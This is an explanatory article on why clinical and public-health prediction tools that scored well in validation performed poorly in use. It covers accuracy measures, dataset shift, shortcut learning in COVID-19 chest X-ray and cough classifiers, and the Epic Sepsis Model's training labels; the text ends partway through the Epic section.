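# Clinical and public-health AI tools that passed validation and failed in use

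## What validation measures, and what changes when a tool is used

Clinical prediction models use the data a hospital or clinic holds about a person to estimate the probability that the person has a condition or will develop one. They range from short formulas that a doctor can work out on paper to neural networks that analyse X-rays, retinal photographs or recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Public-health programmes and social services use similar software to decide whom to test, visit or investigate. By March 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had listed 1,016 with an AI component (Guan, Bates and Zhou, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, 2025).

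Before such a tool goes into use, its developers normally validate it by running it on patients whose outcomes they already know and counting how often it is right. Good results at this stage have often failed to carry over. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace the problem to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease from local figures and it then failed on outside data. Two decades later Tim de Dombal, another pioneer, doubted that a diagnostic engine built on one site's data could work at others. More recently, the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely adopted hospital warning system for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), did poorly on outside data, as Kwong, Erdman and colleagues mention in *The silent trial* (2022).

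### One prediction, from chart to outcome

Suppose a 70-year-old woman is on a ward whose hospital runs a sepsis model. Every hour the software uses her temperature, pulse, blood pressure and latest blood results to estimate her chance of sepsis, say 9%. The hospital has set a threshold of 6%, so the software sends an alert to a nurse's phone. The nurse may see it at once or twenty minutes later. She may already know that the patient is ill, or she may have had eleven false alerts that shift. If she takes this one seriously, she calls a doctor, who examines the patient and may start antibiotics. Whether or not the patient recovers, the outcome might have been the same without the alert.

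A validation study usually covers how a model turns patient data into a score and how a threshold turns that score into a flag. Researchers run the model on old records and compare its flags with what later happened to the patients. Nobody receives an alert, because the patients' care has already ended. These results can show that the data contain a signal, as Taj, Osman and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026). Such a study can't show whether a doctor who received an alert would act differently, or whether the patient would benefit.

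Whether a prediction leads to harm also depends on the later steps. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, point out that staff may catch a wrong output before it does any damage. A correct output can also do damage, for instance when the threshold leads to more referrals than specialists have time to see.

### The accuracy measures

The main measure in most validation papers is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.0. Medical papers often call it the c-statistic, a slightly more general measure that equals the AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes.

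The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then show a risk below 1%, and a surgeon who followed the model would choose the smaller operation.

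This imaginary change destroys the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% have the condition. A model can rank patients well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Calibration matters when people base decisions on the predicted risk. If a clinic offers a biopsy to every man whose risk of aggressive prostate cancer is at least 10%, a model that overestimates the risk will lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

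The threshold is the score above which the tool raises an alert, a referral or an investigation. Choosing one means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each true case found. For ADNEX, experts often recommend 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary large operations for each patient with cancer who gets the right one. In general, a threshold of *t* means accepting up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false positives per true positive, which is nineteen at 5% and one and a half at 40%. In discussions, clinicians from several countries gave acceptable thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%. Because the AUROC ignores this trade-off, Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUROC is high enough to label a model useful. They want papers to also report a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives, weighted according to the threshold.

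Once a hospital has fixed its threshold, sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have or develop the condition. For the nurse with the phone, PPV is the figure that counts, because it is the chance that the alert in her hand is real. It depends on the tool and also on prevalence, the share of people in the whole group who have the condition:

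PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and half of the people in the validation sample are ill. The formula gives a PPV of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If a health service then gives the test to a population in which 2% are ill, the PPV falls to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 15.5%. Out of 1,000 people, the test flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are well, so staff get 98 false alerts out of 116, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. To reach a PPV of even 50% at that prevalence and sensitivity, the test would need a specificity of about 98.2%.

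Differences in prevalence are common, though not always so large. In the ADNEX validation, 49% of the women had a malignant tumour. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) discusses a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, where the malignant share was 26% at oncology centres and 10% at the others.

A high AUROC may also reflect an easier prediction task. The review *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* warns against comparing models that predict at different moments. A model that predicts 12 hours ahead can use signs that appear close to the event, so it may appear more accurate than one that scores patients on admission, when there is more time to intervene. Some models also use information that nobody would have yet when using the tool, which Lasko and colleagues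 call an information leak. If the training records for sepsis include the start of antibiotics, the model is partly detecting that a doctor has already suspected sepsis.

### What each kind of validation can answer

Researchers use "validation" for several procedures that measure different things. Unlike these procedures, a randomised trial of outcomes tests the tool together with the people who use it.

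| Kind of test | What researchers do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Hold back part of the original data, or resample it | Does the model work on other patients from the same source, or did it pick up chance patterns? |
| External validation | Run the model on data from another place or period | Does its accuracy carry over? |
| Local validation | Run it on the data of the site that will use it | Is it accurate on this site's patients and records? |
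| Silent mode | Run it on live data without showing the output to staff | Does it still work on data as they arrive, through the site's own systems? |
| Randomised trial of outcomes | Let chance decide who gets care with the tool, then compare what happens to patients | Are patients better off? |

Accuracy commonly falls between internal and external validation. Van Calster and colleagues report that when researchers tested 104 cardiovascular disease models on outside data, the median c-statistic dropped from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for differences between the patient groups raised it to 0.68. So about a third of the drop arose because the patients in the outside data were more alike, and so harder for any model to tell apart.

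One good external result is weak evidence that a model will perform well elsewhere. Researchers tested a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its AUROC averaged 0.77 but could be expected to fall anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87 in a new group. Calibration varied far more. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model might see less than a quarter of the predicted deaths, or nearly twice as many. Van Calster and colleagues therefore object to calling any model "validated". They treat one external study as a snapshot and recommend a local study before a site adopts a model.

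Archived data can differ from the data a tool receives in use, even when both come from the same hospital. Kwong and colleagues built a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. When they ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney, obstructed or not.

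The new infants were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, so the team first added age and side to the model, but that barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were processed JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. A retrained version reached 0.91 or better in a second silent trial, though its specificity was only a little above 50%. No clinician had seen any of the predictions, so the faulty version could not have affected treatment.

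Many silent evaluations are less thorough than this one. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 of them, published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all the papers reported AUROC, predictive values and similar figures, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against the actual clinical condition of patients at the site. Even a thorough silent trial stops before the output reaches the clinicians who would use it. It can test accuracy, speed and compatibility with incoming data, but according to *High Time for Pathology AI* it can't directly establish that a tool saves pathologists work or changes clinical decisions.

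That requires staff to see the output and researchers to have a comparison group. Taj and colleagues searched for comparative studies of AI tools that clinicians had used on adults in general medical care, and by the end of May 2026 they had found nine, six of them randomised. The tools consistently improved the process of care, for example by shortening the wait for antibiotics. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised, which makes it harder to rule out other explanations. Faster antibiotics are a reasonable goal, but a trial that measures only the wait doesn't show whether more patients survive.

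### Why accuracy moves between sites and over time

A model uses input data, X, to predict an outcome, Y. During development, it learns whatever pattern links X and Y in the available data. Dataset shift is a difference between those data and the data the model receives in use. Statisticians classify it by which part of the pattern has changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. Its training data included few people like them, so its estimates for them rest on little evidence. Changes in routine can have the same effect even when the patients stay the same. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes how a hospital that updates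 its diagnostic screening may stop producing many of the laboratory values a model relies on most.

In label shift, the prevalence, P(Y), changes, but ill patients and well patients each look the same as before. This happens when a model developed before an outbreak is used during one. Guan and colleagues also imagine a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis being moved to one where 20% do. If nothing else differs, the odds of sepsis for any given patient are 2.25 times what the model assumes, since (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.10/0.90) = 2.25. A patient with a score of 10% has a 20% risk, and one with a score of 30% has a risk of about 49%. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same. The fall in PPV from 90% to 15.5% in the worked example is also due to label shift, but there the prevalence falls.

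In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same patient data now correspond to a different probability of the outcome. New guidelines can redefine who counts as having a disease, and a new treatment can make a once-deadly combination of symptoms survivable. Concept shift probably affected EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues note that, in data on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, the model at first predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011, ten years later, it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%. Patients had grown older, which pushed the predictions up, while anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the growing overprediction.

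Changes in hospitals don't fit these textbook definitions neatly. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* questions the common assumption that P(Y|X) stays the same when P(X) changes, because an unmeasured factor may influence both the inputs and the outcome. Meanwhile, the software keeps returning scores in the usual format, with no warning. In *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) call these silent failures, which go unnoticed unless someone is monitoring the tool.

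A shortcut is a feature that tracks the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. One neural network learned to detect hip fractures from 17,587 X-rays and scored an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fractured and unfractured hips in patients of similar age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Much of the model's apparent ability to detect fractures had come from the circumstances in which staff took the X-rays. Lasko and colleagues are reasonably reluctant to call this cheating, since a radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why. But a radiologist who moves to a new hospital can learn how it works, while a model that isn't updated will keep applying the patterns it learned from the old one.

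A proxy label is a recorded quantity that a model is trained to predict in place of what its users care about. Lasko and colleagues discuss a 1997 model of survival in pneumonia. Its builders wanted to know which patients could safely go home, but the records showed only who survived with ordinary hospital care. They stated their assumption that survival at home would be similar for low-risk patients. Patients with asthma did well in the records because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care, and they would have done much worse at home. Validation on more records of the same kind would not expose the mistake, because those records would also show only survival with hospital care.

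### What staff do with the output

Once a patient's score crosses the alert threshold, the result depends on how staff respond. Alert fatigue means that staff pay less attention to alerts because most are false or unhelpful. At a PPV of 15.5%, more than five alerts in six are false, so a nurse who learns to ignore them is responding sensibly to her experience, even though some will be real. Studies that Sebin and Karaman Sebin review found that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the notifications repeat.

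Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, cited in the same review, advice from a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an image-based explanation of the advice did not significantly reduce this effect. A doctor's review is therefore a weak safeguard unless the doctor has the time, knowledge and authority to overrule the tool.

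Acting on a tool's predictions can also alter the outcomes or records that people later use to judge or retrain it. This is called a feedback loop. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops the condition, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment.

### Three meanings of failure

When people say that a medical AI tool failed, they may mean that it was less accurate than promised, brought no benefit, or did measurable harm. Each claim needs its own evidence. Researchers can show lower accuracy just by running the tool on the site's own data and comparing the results with the original figures. But an inaccurate tool may do no harm if staff ignore it or catch its errors.

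To show that a tool brings no benefit, researchers need to compare patients whose doctors used it with similar patients whose doctors did not. An accurate tool can bring no benefit because it tells doctors what they already know, or because they have no better treatment to offer. A small trial can miss a real effect, so the lack of a significant difference in such a trial does not prove that the tool has no benefit.

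Measured harm means that people ended up worse off than they would have been without the tool, through a missed diagnosis, a needless procedure, or care given to the wrong person. Evidence of it is the scarcest of all. Sebin and Karaman Sebin found no estimate of how often healthcare AI injures patients relative to how often clinicians use it. They cite an analysis in which 16% of 266 incident reports on devices with machine learning described actual harm. These reports show that harm occurs, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many times clinicians used the devices without incident. They also rarely distinguish problems caused by the AI from those caused by the hardware, the data transfer or the user.

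Researchers studying tools in use seldom set out to measure harm. The review *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* found that researchers rarely planned to measure false positives, automation bias or alert burden, and rarely quantified them afterwards. A second review, *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, found that researchers in two of eleven studies had planned to monitor adverse events, mainly by asking patients about side effects. None of the eleven studies reported how often clinicians followed or overrode the tool's advice.

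## COVID-19 diagnosis from chest images and coughs

In early 2020, hospitals had too few tests for COVID-19. The standard test, RT-PCR, detects the virus's genetic material in a swab from the airways. Results could take days, and in early studies the test missed about three in ten infected patients. Chest X-rays are quick and cheap, and almost every hospital can take them. Many research groups therefore trained neural networks to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and in CT scans, which image the lungs in slices. Others tried recordings of coughs and voices.

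Published results were often close to perfect. A meta-analysis cited in *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* gave a pooled AUROC of 0.96 for models that tell COVID-19 from other pneumonias. Scores were usually much lower on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data, mainly because the models relied on shortcuts, a problem radiology researchers had already run into two years earlier.

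### A warning from 2018

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both sets had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

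Pneumonia was far more common in one training set than in the other. It appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so anyone who knew where an X-ray came from could already make a good guess. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and just ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Its AUROC is then

AUROC = (1 + *a* − *b*) / 2

where *a* is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and *b* is the share of all other images that do. In the full data, *a* is about 0.91 and *b* about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images. Networks have no trouble getting this information, either. One that the team trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

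To test whether pneumonia networks exploit such differences, the team drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each site, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sites. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one site as at the other, the network scored higher on new images from the same mixture than it did when the cases were evenly split, but it did not score higher on images from Indiana.

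### How researchers assembled the 2020 datasets

In the spring of 2020, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, while archives of older X-rays were free to download. A typical dataset took its positive images from a collection on the code-sharing site GitHub, whose curators had gathered them from journal figures and websites. The negative images came from an existing archive, often the NIH's. In the formula above, *a* is then 1 and *b* is 0, so a network that recognises the source and learns nothing about the disease can reach an AUROC of 1.0.

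Many features of an image could reveal its source. Journal figures often carry arrows, and publishers crop and compress them. Very ill patients are X-rayed from the front because they can't stand for the usual view from behind. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed 61 papers and found that 16 had used pneumonia images from an archive of patients aged one to five as a comparison. A network could separate these children from adults with COVID-19 by the size of the rib cage. The reviewers also describe an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images and could still identify the source with an AUROC of at least 0.92.

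Other researchers then merged these collections and published them under new names. Roberts and colleagues call the results "Frankenstein datasets". Someone who downloads two of them may train a network on one and test it on the other without realising that they contain the same images.

The most widely used collection, COVIDx, combined five public sources. Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, traced its images to their original labels. Of 4,305 "pneumonia" images from the largest source, only 264 (about 6%) had originally carried that label. The rest showed other problems, such as masses or fluid around the lungs. The "normal" class contained only healthy-looking chests. This made the classes easier to separate than they would be in a hospital, where many patients without pneumonia have something else wrong with their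 lungs.

### How DeGrave and colleagues exposed the shortcuts

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, deliberately built a dataset whose positive and negative images came from different sources. They took 408 COVID-19 X-rays from the GitHub collection and 112,120 negatives from the NIH archive, and dropped images taken at unsuitable angles. They then trained a network with a design used in several published studies. It did very well on unseen images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

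The team also trained a network on the Spanish images. They expected fewer shortcuts there, because the positives and negatives came from one region and a single research group had published both. But the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets dated from different periods. This network also scored highly on images from its own sources and poorly on the other dataset.

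Before attributing the performance gap to shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Simpler models showed the same gap, so excess complexity was not the cause. Differences in labeling were another possible cause, because the Spanish archive counted anyone with a positive laboratory test as a case, even if the X-ray looked clear. The team repeated the test, counting an X-ray as a case only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

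Next they made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Some of the highlighted areas were in the lungs, as they should be. Others were at the edges of the image, on the diaphragm, or on the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources of the positive and negative images.

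A saliency map shows only the features that one network used. To find everything that distinguished the two groups of images, the team trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images, to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. This network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of disease, but it also frequently added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The original network reliably assigned the altered images to their new class.

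Finally, the researchers edited the X-rays. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image raised the network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. In another negative image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had so large an effect. The marker and shoulder edits are the best evidence in the study because they changed the network's output without changing the patient's lungs.

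The problem showed up in the Spanish images because some of the clues, such as the markers, were different there. DeGrave and colleagues warn that other shortcuts work equally well at a new hospital. A network can detect a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam almost anywhere. If more of the infected patients are men at both the old and new hospitals, a network that detects sex will gain accuracy at both. Patient positioning also differed between positives and negatives in both datasets. Some of the accuracy that remained in Spain may therefore have come from shortcuts too, and the team concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance reflected the disease.

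It is sensible for developers to use explanation methods such as saliency maps before any tool reaches a clinic, but the maps can miss shortcuts, which are image features a network relies on that are unrelated to the disease. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) tried a similar method on their own network and could not tell whether it was still using shortcuts. Saliency maps highlight particular areas, so they can miss a difference in contrast across the whole image, for example.

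### Published models on outside images

Two of the best-known networks, COVID-Net and CoroNet, each had a reported accuracy of about 93%. In *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?*, Banerjee, Sinha and colleagues (2020) tested both on X-rays taken before the pandemic, so any positive result was a false alarm. COVID-Net classified 55.3% of the images as COVID-19 in one archive of hospital X-rays taken between 2002 and 2017, and 23.4% in a second archive.

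In the NIH archive it was only 0.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this is because the archive has fewer images of cloudy lungs, which are easy to mistake for COVID-19. But COVID-Net was trained on COVIDx, which took most of its negative images from the same archive, so the network may simply have recognised them.

The team also had 4,176 X-rays from four Emory hospitals, with the patients' PCR results. COVID-Net flagged 61% of the images from infected patients and 61% of those from everyone else, so its flags did not help identify who was infected. CoroNet rarely flagged anyone and missed 1,915 of 2,044 positive images, or 94%. Some of these misses were unavoidable, because a person can test positive and still have a clear X-ray.

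Harkness and colleagues trained three published network designs, COVID-Net, CoroNet and DarkCovidNet, on the COVIDx dataset to classify chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or no pneumonia. The networks were right on 86% to 88% of COVIDx test images. On 1,369 X-rays from Leeds Teaching Hospitals, DarkCovidNet was right 45% of the time, COVID-Net 44% and CoroNet 22%. Labelling every Leeds image as COVID-19 would also have been right 45% of the time, since 611 of them came from COVID-19 patients.

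Ben Ahmed and colleagues cropped each image to the lungs, which removes the letters and arrows. Their network still had an AUROC of 1.00 on images from sources it had trained on and 0.38 on images from new sources. A score that far below 0.5, the level expected by chance, suggests that features of the new sources led the network to the wrong answer.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that cropping may fail because scanners and their software produce images that differ in contrast and sharpness, including within the lungs. The team took X-rays of healthy chests, divided them at random, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Although trained only on healthy chests, the networks separated the positive and negative images in COVIDx with AUROCs of 0.81 when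 trained on contrast and 0.84 when trained on sharpness. On three datasets that medical professionals had curated, they performed close to chance.

Zhang and colleagues then compared two COVID-19 networks, one trained on COVIDx and the other on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. The COVIDx network was perfect on its own test images but barely better than chance on images from elsewhere. The Henry Ford network scored a modest 0.78 on its own test images and roughly the same on images from elsewhere, so a buyer who relied on the internal scores would have chosen the wrong network. Some networks fell between these extremes. The one in *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* lost some accuracy on outside data but remained useful.

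| Network | Training images | AUROC, same sources | AUROC, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues, first network | COVID-19 from Germany, pneumonia from the US | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues, second network | Both from the Valencia region | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Zhang and colleagues, COVIDx network | Mixed public sources | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Henry Ford network | Same hospitals, same months | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
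| *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline* | Hospital X-rays | 0.925 | 0.798 and 0.839 |

Chest X-rays may not contain much more evidence of COVID-19 than radiologists and AI already detect. *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence* reports an AUROC of 0.67 for radiologists and 0.68 for the AI at identifying COVID-19 from X-rays. Many infected people have normal lungs, and COVID-19 pneumonia looks much like other kinds, so a perfect score on this task should have raised suspicion.

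Even a model with a credible score can perform worse as the patients change. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a network that had an AUROC of 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic. Its AUROC was 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran to January 2022.

### How common the flaws were

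Roberts and colleagues looked for every paper from January to early October 2020 that used machine learning on chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 papers, kept 415 after reading titles and abstracts, and kept 319 after reading the full texts. They then dropped any paper that did not describe its methods well enough for others to repeat them, which left 61 in the preprint and 62 in the 2021 journal version. They judged that none of the models in the remaining papers was of potential clinical use.

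Of the 61 papers, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the other seven were unclear about something important. In 47, the researchers tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. One of the 13 papers with an external test used a dataset that contained images the model had been trained on.

The reviewers assessed the evidence for the models but did not run them. A model can be better than its paper suggests, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they excluded several articles from leading journals only because they described their methods in too little detail. Still, a hospital choosing a tool in late 2020 would have had no sound study to rely on.

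Papers of this kind continue to appear. *COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images*, from September 2025, reports that a network found more than 98% of cases in a pooled collection of scans from 87,231 patients in 19 countries. That figure comes from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly split one dataset into training and test parts. Unless they keep all the images from each source in the same part, a network can score well by recognising where an image came from.

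### Coughs and voices

Researchers also claimed that AI could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Anyone with a smartphone could record a cough at home, which would have made mass screening very cheap. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 papers by July 2022 that reported evidence for this claim. In 44 of them, the main accuracy score was above 0.90.

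Coppock and colleagues then ran a much larger test as part of the UK government's pandemic response, using recordings from 67,842 volunteers with PCR results, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. A spoken sentence worked better than the other sounds they tried. When they split the volunteers at random into training and test groups, their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.846, which seemed to support the earlier papers.

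The problem came from how the study recruited volunteers. Many came through the national testing service, where most people took a test because they felt ill. Infection and symptoms were therefore much more strongly correlated among the volunteers (0.66) than in a general population with 2% infected (an estimated 0.15). A classifier could do well by detecting that someone sounded unwell, whatever the cause.

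To remove this advantage, the team compared infected and uninfected people of the same age, gender and reported symptoms, and the AUROC fell to 0.619. Further analysis suggested that some of the remaining performance came from factors the team had not measured, possibly including the room where people recorded themselves.

Matching on symptoms may seem too strict, since a cough caused by COVID-19 is a real sign of it, so Coppock and colleagues also built test groups that resembled the general population. They compared the recordings with a simple questionnaire in these groups, because people can report a cough themselves. When 20% of the uninfected had symptoms, the questionnaire (plus age and gender) had an AUROC of 0.757 and the audio 0.733. Using both gave 0.787, so the recordings did add some information.

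To judge whether that small gain would be worth having, the team estimated how many infections each method would prevent and subtracted a cost for people who isolated needlessly. Adding audio to the questionnaire improved the result under some assumptions about prevalence and cost, and worsened it under others. On a separate dataset, the questionnaire scored 0.81 and the audio scored 0.68.

### The few tools that ran in hospitals

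Almost all testing of these tools used stored images and recordings. In *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) wrote that a year into the pandemic, no COVID-19 imaging model that worked across hospitals was in daily use, and researchers had tried few in real time. Their own model was an exception, running in 12 hospitals of M Health Fairview, a Minnesota health system.

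The developers had been more careful than most. They trained the network mainly on Fairview's own X-rays, used software to isolate the lungs, and tested the network on several outside datasets before launch. Its AUROC was above 0.95 on public COVID-19 images, a score they called unrealistic. It was 0.80 on Fairview X-rays from July 2020, 0.76 at Indiana University and 0.72 at Emory. The network went live on 10 November 2020, and its AUROC was 0.70 in the first week and 0.70 again on 5,335 X-rays from January to March 2021.

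Of the earlier tests, Emory's came closest to the live result. Its X-rays all dated from March to July 2020, whereas Indiana's negative images came from 2019, before the pandemic, which gave the network more opportunity to separate the two groups by differences unrelated to the disease. The live task was also harder than the earlier tests. The network scored only patients who had no COVID-19 result yet or had tested negative, and it performed poorly on mild cases. Half of the infected patients scored 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy did not decline over the following weeks, so the loss was present from the start.

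Fairview ran the tool for research, and Sun and colleagues measured only its accuracy, not its effect on doctors' decisions or on patients. They argue, plausibly but without testing it, that a tool with an AUROC of 0.70 might still help alongside other evidence, much as a white blood cell count helps a doctor who suspects appendicitis.

They also suggest adding vital signs, laboratory values and symptoms to the X-ray. Researchers in Oxford developed CURIAL, a triage model that uses routine blood tests and vital signs instead of images. It can't learn from side markers or image borders, but it could still learn from patterns in whom doctors chose to test.

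A tool in Singapore kept its accuracy in live use because it detected pneumonia of any kind, not COVID-19 specifically. Sim, Ting and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model*, trained a network to detect pneumonia in people who came to the national COVID-19 screening centre. They judged it against the opinion of two senior radiologists, so the correct answer was something an expert could see in the image. Many of the training X-rays also came from the same centre. The AUROC was 0.94 in a trial before launch and 0.95 on 3,714 X-rays in live use.

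The same network would have been almost useless as a test for the virus. It flagged only 48 of the 607 people with a positive PCR result, because most of them had few symptoms or none. The centre used it to move suspicious X-rays to the top of the radiologists' list. Average reporting time fell from nine minutes in the three weeks before launch to seven in the three weeks after, but other things may also have changed. Sim and colleagues say that so few patients had pneumonia that the gain in efficiency does not yet fully justify the tool.

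None of these studies documents harm to a patient. COVID-Net, CoroNet and the audio classifiers were tested without affecting anyone's care, though a clinic relying on CoroNet could have wrongly reassured most of its infected patients. In Singapore, where the network's output did affect care, it missed 40 of 189 pneumonia cases. Radiologists still read those X-rays, but without giving them priority, and Sim and colleagues did not report whether any patient was harmed while waiting.

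## The Epic Sepsis Model in American hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model has run in hundreds of hospitals, whereas few of the COVID-19 imaging networks ever ran in one. It alerts nurses and doctors during ordinary care. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells the software that hospitals use to keep patient records, and had 41.3% of the US inpatient market in 2025. Hospitals that use this software can add the sepsis model to it.

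*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% rise in mortality. But sepsis has no definitive test, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to hospital records, and they disagree about the rules. Much of the dispute about Epic's model is about which patients had sepsis and when it began.

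### What version 1 learned to predict

Epic built the first version from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It is a penalised logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs, with a penalty that keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. According to Epic in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, the model has 50 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses, past visits and medication orders. The output is a score from 0 to 100, which most hospitals in the later studies recalculated every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

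To train the model, Epic had to label which past patients had sepsis and when it started. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the start at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Both choices were convenient because the information was already in the records, but billing habits differ between hospitals, and if nobody noticed a patient's sepsis, there was no intervention to mark its start. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

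Judged by its own label, the model did well. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 across three sites.

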